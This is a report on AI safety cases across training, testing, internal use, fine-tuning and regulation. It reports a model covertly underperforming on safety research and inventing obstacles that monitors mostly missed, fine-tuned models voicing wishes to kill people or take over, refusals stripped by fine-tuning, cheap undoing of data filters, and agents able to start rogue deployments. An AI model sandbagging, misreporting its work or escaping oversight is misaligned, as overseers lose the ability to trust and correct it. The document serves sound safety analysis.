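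After a breach, the argument for internal use would lack support. The company could reduce M's permissions until someone had repaired the monitor or shown that a lower catch rate was enough.

An indicator can't measure a problem that nobody has thought of. Habli replies that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find or analyse, or is given low priority. This fits the GPT-4o update, where some testers had noticed something wrong. A dynamic safety case should therefore take such impressions into account, for example through a rule that two testers with the same concern can reopen a claim.

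### Estimating misuse after release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole argument on an estimate that the developer keeps updating. The example is a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The safeguards include refusals, filters, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

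Experts first write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need to make. Red-teamers, paid according to their success, then try to get the model to answer them, while the developer records how long they take. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer lets them keep their account but adds the time the ban would have taken from them. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to get round the identity checks.

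The developer puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected assistant would make 5 requests a day and need 300 answers for a 10% chance of success. That takes 60 days. If red-teamers need 90 days to get 300 answers past the safeguards, an attacker reaches the same 10% chance after 150 days. Many attackers would have given up by then. The estimated annual harm is:

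a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The harm the assistant adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

After release, the red team keeps working for months and looks for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If a new jailbreak reduces the 90 days in the example to 10, an attacker needs only 70 days in total, and the risk estimate rises at once. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attacks take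 a long time to prepare, so responding within a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow for harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave that problem open.

Changes to the safeguards affect specific claims in this argument, including that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use and that the developer keeps the safeguards in place for as long as the assistant is available. If a product team makes a filter less sensitive, the red team can repeat its attacks, and the developer can use the model to estimate how much risk the change adds.

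Clymer and colleagues have the developer retrain both the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and they count this as a safeguard. After the GPT-4o update, a reviewer might ask for evidence that daily retraining doesn't alter the assistant in other ways. Retraining only the filters would be easier to defend, because the assistant's own test results would still apply.

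Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain settings, many based on expert judgement. Cautious guesses make the developer less likely to underestimate the risk, but they may also cause false alarms and needless work. The estimate is probably most useful for comparisons, such as whether a new jailbreak matters more than a weaker filter, because some of the same guesses affect both sides.

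### Cost and thresholds

Checking every update takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the developer wants to know if an update raises the rate to 1.5%. Under common statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the increase), testers need about 7,700 runs of each version. That may be practical for short questions, but if each run is a ten-hour task, it comes to 77,000 hours of running time per version. With fewer runs, testers may find no significant increase only because the test was too small to detect one.

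People also have to respond to the indicators. A company with 50 independent indicators like the one for M's monitor would have at least one false alarm in about 70% of weeks, and staff might start to dismiss the alarms as train drivers dismiss a buzzer. Software can help trace the consequences of each alarm, but an engineer still has to decide which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid found such software vital for all but trivial examples.

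There is also little agreement on where to set the thresholds. Denney and Pai can start from an approved level of risk because civil aviation has procedures for setting one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* finds that the thresholds used for AI are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context, so a model may pass one and fail another. A company that sets its own thresholds could also choose ones it expects never to reach, or relax them after a breach. A partial remedy is to fix the thresholds before work on an update begins and require someone outside the product team to approve any change to them, much as the FDA does for change plans.

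## When others fine-tune the model after release

The rules for reopening a safety case assume that whoever changes the model also holds the case, but customers and downloaders usually don't. If a hospital fine-tunes model M on its referral letters, the result is a model the developer never tested. The hospital can't see M's training records, and the developer may not know what the hospital did. Someone who fine-tunes M to misuse it won't write a safety case. Fine-tuning by outsiders is therefore the hardest phase change for a safety case to cover, because the system in use is no longer the one the case describes.

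Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the copy stays on the developer's computers. The developer can reject the examples, test the copy, put filters around it and switch it off. An open-weight release gives up all these controls. Anyone can train the model on anything, leave out the filters and pass the result on, and the developer can't recall the copies. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only where people reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

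### Narrow training with broad effects

Someone who fine-tunes a released model can make it dangerous by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that it was willing to kill people and that it wanted to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of this effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, depended on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

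In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. When only some of the examples were wrong, misalignment appeared once they made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A customer with careless data might therefore accidentally cause this problem, although natural human-written data produced broad misalignment only under limited conditions.

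Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns inside the model that they call persona features. One feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to recurring stories about villains and domination in web pages used for pre-training.

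The cause therefore lies partly in a phase that the modifier never sees, but the original developer doesn't yet know how to remove it there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pre-training data. One was trained on extra text about aligned AI and behaved better as a result. But all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, so a developer can't assume that good behaviour at release will survive someone else's training.

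Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code causes in GPT-4o, then tested for it in 12 open-weight models, fine-tuning each one twice. Only two models became misaligned both times. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment appeared, so stopping training early would have avoided it. They conclude that the problem is preventable.

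That conclusion seems too strong for a safety case. Only two models showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, so results from small models are weak evidence about the largest ones. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned on the main test, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of task performance. Some of that result reflects the overlap between medical advice and the test's questions about safety. Stopping early also helps only if the modifier knows to look for the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will behave afterwards. If this holds up, developers could tell modifiers in advance which subjects to test.

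A developer that hosts fine-tuning can do more, but it can't rely on screening the customer's examples alone. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocent-looking data may get past a service's filters. The developer also has to test each fine-tuned model on subjects the customer never mentioned and compare it with the original. It can also monitor the model's internal features. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the main persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which ordinary tests detected nothing.

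Repairs are also possible. About 120 examples of secure code reduced one model's misalignment to 0.1%. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all the task performance. But a repair can leave misalignment that testers miss unless they happen to use the prompts that trigger it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three fixes used in production reduced misalignment, but some still appeared in response to triggers, including entirely harmless prompts.

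### Testing the worst version someone could make

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to consider how others might deliberately modify it. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this for the larger model. They played an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

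The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking challenges. For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

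The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version barely improved and still scored below o3. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the threshold in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

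This is much better evidence for an open release than a test of whether the published model refuses dangerous requests, because it measures what a capable attacker could do with the file. The developer still has to argue several steps in its safety case. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint and describe the released model as similar in ability. They had a fairly small amount of specialist data and simple agent software, and they didn't train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. They tested only biology and hacking, because they judged the model far from dangerous at improving AI itself. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for foreseeing misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, so other developers may have trouble deciding which worst cases to test.

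Attackers' methods also improve while the published weights stay the same. Many of the failures in the hacking tests were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Better software around the model might fix some of them. OpenAI could repeat the tests with newer methods, but a worrying result would come too late to change the release. The argument therefore needs to show a wide margin below the threshold before release.

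OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do, which strengthens OpenAI's point. But they acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one developer taking a large step. A safety case should therefore also set a limit on the absolute risk.

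### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper that accompanies EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep that knowledge out of the model instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first removed training documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, with no visible loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

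They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards that developers add after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on a set of Wikipedia articles also quickly weakened circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge. Filtering therefore also helps when people fine-tune a model without meaning any harm.

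The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is weaker against behavioural tendencies because these don't depend on a small set of documents. The results on emergent misalignment fit this view. A developer can therefore use filtering to support a claim about what a modified model knows, but not about how it will behave.

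Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed that the effects of filtering training data last longer than those of later fixes, but has cast doubt on whether they last long enough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on medical text and compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In the largest models, attackers needed 13 times as much text to undo the filtering of individual tokens as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to undo the filtering of whole documents.

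In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's imagined attacker has a budget more than 12,000 times that amount. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

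The price of computing is therefore a weak basis for a safety claim, at least for models of this size. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the greater obstacle, and mention that the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Data on the practical details of weapons may be hard to get, but most of the relevant viral proteins are in public databases. An author who relies on filtering should say where an attacker would get the missing data and how much it would cost.

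Two other findings are more encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rose with the size of the model, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pre-training data and also trained the model, during pre-training, to do badly on such text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to an $80 attack, the attack would still cost only about $1,600.

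### One argument for open weights, a separate one for a service

The safety case for an open-weight model after release has to rely on evidence gathered before release. The developer can't make a control argument because it has no safeguards left, and emergent misalignment shows that a trustworthiness argument may fail after a little fine-tuning. That leaves an inability argument, which has to show what the developer kept out of pre-training, how hard it is to put back, and how dangerous the worst modified version was in tests. The deployment argument then consists almost entirely of the training and testing arguments, so the three can't be separate.

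If a company decides to publish a model's weights after pre-training has finished, it can no longer filter the training data without starting again. The reviewer of a training run should therefore ask whether the company might ever release the weights. If it might, the company has to include the filtering in its safety argument for training and cite it in its argument for release.

A separate deployment argument is more workable for a hosted service. The developer can argue that it screens the customer's data, tests each fine-tuned version, monitors its use and withdraws it if something goes wrong. All the evidence comes from the service, which the developer can improve after release. In a made-up example, customers create 2,000 versions of model M, 1% of them become misaligned, and the tests catch 90% of those. Two misaligned versions would still go into use, so the argument can't rest on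 the tests alone.

The safety argument for a hosted model still depends on nobody stealing the weights. A thief would have an open-weight model that its developer had never prepared for release. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data offers some protection. To make filtering less limiting for honest users, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted customers' copies of the model look up that knowledge in a separate database.

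### Who owns the argument after a modification

The developer and the fine-tuner each know only what they did to the model, so neither can write the whole argument alone. Each claim could reasonably go to whichever of them can check it, using the same lists of assumptions and guarantees as between phases.

| Claim | Owner for a hosted service | Owner for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible fine-tuning gives the model a dangerous ability that anyone can use | Original developer, who can also rely on screening and filters | Original developer, before release |
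| This modification hasn't caused harmful behaviour elsewhere | Original developer, with the customer's help | Modifier |
| The modified model is safe enough for its new use | Customer | Modifier |
| Someone can withdraw the model if it causes harm | Original developer | Modifier, for its own copies only |

The original developer has to take responsibility for the first claim when weights are open, because malicious modifiers won't accept any duties. The developer could publish the information honest modifiers need, such as which subjects it filtered out and which kinds of fine-tuning caused problems in its tests. The hospital could then concentrate on its own task and on checking that the model hadn't changed in other ways.

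The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, and a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may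 still have duties of its own.

The one-third rule is simple to apply but a poor measure of danger. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, which puts its share of computing roughly 600 times below the threshold. Fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code takes far less computing. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission assesses this case by case. The Commission could in principle count a small but dangerous change. But modifiers who look only at the computing figure will usually conclude that they have no duties as providers of the model.

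A separate rule covers systems built on a model. According to CERRE, a European think tank, someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider (*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). This could apply to a hospital even if it fine-tunes the model only slightly. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so a safety case can't yet rely on those rules to make modifiers do their share of the safety work.

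The Act also doesn't require modifiers to tell the original developer what they have changed. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends contracts that require modifiers to report any fine-tuning promptly, allow audits and supply documents. A developer can enforce such terms on customers of its own service, because it knows who they are and can cut them off. It can't identify or cut off an anonymous downloader, so a safety case for open weights shouldn't assume that modifiers will report their changes.

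## What company policies and laws take as the unit of the argument

A safety case has to fit the documents that company policy and the law require, and few of those documents are organized by the phases of a model's life. California's SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a model and separate summaries of the risk from internal use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a report on each model and updates to that report. Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly tie their reviews to releases, while Anthropic reports on its whole range of models every few months.

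| Unit | Example | What triggers a report | What it covers | What can fall between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release | SB 53's transparency report | A new or substantially changed model goes to outside users | The model as released | Earlier internal use; models that the company never releases |
| One model over its life | The EU Code's Model Report | The model reaches the EU market; later, a material change or the passing of six months | The model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead | Models that never reach the market; risks from several models together |
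| One kind of use | SB 53's summaries on internal use | A schedule, normally every three months | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Tests run by outsiders; people who are neither staff nor customers |
| One company over a period | Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months have passed | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | Whatever changes after the report's cut-off date |

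None of these policies or laws takes training or testing as its unit. A company that wanted to make the separate arguments described earlier would have to fit them into a document designed for something else, or write a document that isn't required.

### Anthropic's reports on the whole company

Anthropic used to make a separate argument for each model. Its 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below certain capability thresholds. According to Anthropic (2026), the company promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a separate report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. That report already went beyond a single model, since its first general claim, quoted in a review by METR (2026), was about "any model trained under our current standard". Two weeks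 later, Anthropic rewrote its policy so that the argument covered the company as a whole.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing anything. The report covers all models that are public on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It must include an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

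With these intervals, a model released the day after a coverage date could be out for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic must therefore also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Because it may compare a new model with any model analysed in an earlier system card, a series of small improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, although the regular report would eventually cover them.

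If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a useful check on the company's judgement, but it comes after the company has taken the risk.

The August 2026 Risk Report shows that a company-wide unit can cover unreleased models. It describes two: Model 1, which is similar to Claude Mythos 5, and Model 2, which is somewhat more capable. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have required a report on it. According to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.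 On 449 real research problems from inside the company, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

The report's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, and Anthropic uses training and testing mainly as evidence for them. The third claim, for example, is that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four supporting claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models actually had, and the alignment assessment. For internal use, the report also makes the claims about preventing harm mentioned earlier. It has about one page on the review before internal deployment, and about one page on all the models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2.

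The Risk Report combines the phases, as supporters of a whole-life case want, but only for one hazard at a time and only for the strongest models. Many of its claims also share an assumption, which can make a risk budget unreliable. The report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that many of the other claims fail if this one does, and that Anthropic acknowledges this.

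A report on the company can also include failures that belong to no particular release. thezvi lists several from August, including that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Another involves the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. 吕 explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned them off for about 50,000 outside contractors. The same setting turned off the logs, so normal monitoring didn't detect the problem. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

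Those contractors were neither customers nor employees, so if public use and internal use had separate arguments, each could have omitted them on the assumption that the other covered them. A company-wide argument didn't prevent the problem either, since Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the filters were still off. But the company-wide format did provide a second report, six months later, in which Anthropic could correct the first.

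The August report's coverage date was 15 July, before Anthropic had found the first of its testing incidents. The company took the incidents into account anyway and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its policy allows newer information in a report but doesn't guarantee that such information will be complete.

Later documents relied on the new rating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the risk as "low" and cites the August report for the reason. This is like a reference from one GSN module to another, and it requires the same check. The August argument was about Mythos 5 and Model 2, so somebody has to show that it also holds for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview prepared for this kind of reuse with one section on observations that could change the assessment and another on extrapolating to future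 models. Any report that others will cite could usefully include both.

It is less clear what happens if a Risk Report is unconvincing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model above the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the August report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about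 itself. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that they don't coincide with a release or serve as a "stopping function". The reports do roughly what Greenblatt wanted, but they share that proposal's drawback for anyone who has to approve a particular training run.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring safety cases by name. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. For abilities that could speed up AI research, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployments, reasoning that such a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company.

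The unit is therefore one model in one kind of deployment, and a safety case is required only above a threshold. Below the threshold, the company needs only to argue that the model lacks the ability, as it did in its scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The term "large-scale" also sets no obvious due date for the safety case when use grows gradually. For example, ten researchers might try a model in March, and 5,000 employees might depend on it by June.

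OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses two reports, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and advises the company's leadership. The framework applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and to agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. It also applies when a change in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or publishing its weights, means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably fit. This last rule is a simple form of change-impact analysis.

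OpenAI's two thresholds also apply to different phases. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. This makes sense because a more dangerous model can do harm earlier. But the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype still being tested, so a policy that starts from a planned release can take effect after the most dangerous activity has begun.

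### European and American law

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a single safety case for each model's whole life. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree that they should assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. They then fully assess the model before putting it on the market.

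The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. DeepMind's outside reviewers had found that the company's safety case on scheming lacked this second element. A company has to update its report if it has reason to think that the justification has been materially undermined, for instance by a serious incident or by new tools. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

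This is close to the practice in British nuclear power, except that the authorities first see the case much later. The AI Office gets the Model Report when the model reaches the market, and the earlier evaluations are part of the company's own process. It is also less clear how far the Code applies to a model that a company uses only in-house.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses more than one unit. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months,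 or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public has no right to see these summaries.

Outside testing fits poorly into this arrangement. Under SB 53, a company doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly for evaluation, so a test at a partner's site needs no transparency report. Whether such a test counts as internal use is open to interpretation. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of its definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It isn't clear that the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would meet any of them.

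New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026. It treats internal use similarly but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. A company that writes an internal-use argument for California should be able to reuse most of it for New York.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer would then need to complete its argument by one date, as an aircraft maker does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The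 company would then be the unit of the argument, and the evaluators could follow a model from training through testing to use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but sets no binding safety standards.

### Whether a release is the right moment

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that tests tied to a public release come too late, because someone can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue unintended aims while the company uses it for research. A company may have used the model internally for months before the pre-release tests start. METR wanted companies to test earlier and more regularly, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to tell outsiders more about their strongest internal models.

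Events in the summer of 2026 supported METR's view of where harm can start, but the best reply is that rules tied to release are easier to enforce. A release has a public date, and a regulator can refuse the permission a company wants. The model is also more or less finished, so there is a definite version to test. Internal use has none of these advantages. It begins gradually, outsiders can't see it, and under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies the company itself judges when a model is risky enough, or its use widespread enough, to need an argument. A regulator would need access to the company's records before it could enforce that timing.

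The enforcement argument justifies keeping a check at release, but it doesn't justify waiting until then to ask for the first safety argument. A regulator could refuse to consider a release unless the company had dated safety arguments for training, testing and internal use, each written when that activity began. The company would then have a commercial reason to write them on time. This wouldn't work for a model that the company never intends to sell.

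In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During such a pause, a rule based on releases requires nothing, even if training and internal use continue, but the three-to-six-month schedule in Anthropic's own policy still applies.

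METR has since tried an alternative, which it describes as based on companies instead of models and plans to repeat. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

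Even without legal powers, outsiders got an arrangement in which the companies couldn't block the final report, an improvement on earlier reviews. But any company could have left without the public finding out, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A regulator that relied on such reports would learn about the period it most needs to know about, but only from companies that chose to stay.

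### Models that build and test their successors

A safety case that covers one model from design to retirement may still be too narrow, because models now help to make other models. Model M may write the code for training model N, generate some of N's training data, build the tests that N has to pass and read the resulting transcripts. If M does any of this badly, the fault carries over into N's safety case, and the people who wrote it may never have looked at M.

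Anthropic's policy describes this danger, in which AI systems used within major AI companies could manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. METR lists eight routes to catastrophe from the Opus 4.6 report, and four of them involve safety research or future models, including back doors in code and poisoned training data. The August report covers these routes too but, as thezvi notes, assesses only present models. It covers the risk that Mythos 5 or Model 2 might corrupt a later model, but leaves the safety of that later model to another report.

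In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capabilities tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

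The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right, so the drop wasn't necessarily an attempt to protect a successor or gain power. For a safety case, the model's motive matters less than the fact that it didn't refuse openly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

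Suppose M searches N for flaws, and N has 20 that M could find. If M has an independent 16% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds none is about 3%. If M secretly underperforms and the 16% falls to 10%, the chance of a clean result rises to about 12%. The example uses OpenAI's percentages only for illustration. Poor work on safety tests tends to make the next model look safer because fewer problems turn up. Poor work on capability tests can also make it look safer, by making it look weaker.

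The doubt can also build up over generations. If a company is 95% confident that each model hasn't corrupted the evidence about the next one, it can be only about 77% confident that none of five models in a row has done so. A long record of well-behaved models is therefore weaker support than it seems if each model helped to assess the next. This matters for Anthropic's August argument, which relies partly on experience with its earlier models.

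When a model reviews its own safety assessment, the support it provides can be circular. The August report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude. According to thezvi, the review includes a real criticism, that Anthropic may be shaping its models to do well on what it measures. People can check such a criticism, so it is useful whoever makes it. Claude's approval, however, counts only if Claude is trustworthy, which is what the assessment is trying to establish.

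Lists of assumptions and guarantees can connect models as well as phases. The case for N would list every model that wrote its training code, produced its data, or built or graded its tests, along with the assumptions made about each. Those assumptions need support. If M is a public model, its own safety case might provide it, as long as that case covers research work as well as conversations with customers. If M is an internal model like Model 2, the company may have no separate case to cite and would then have to write one for this use.

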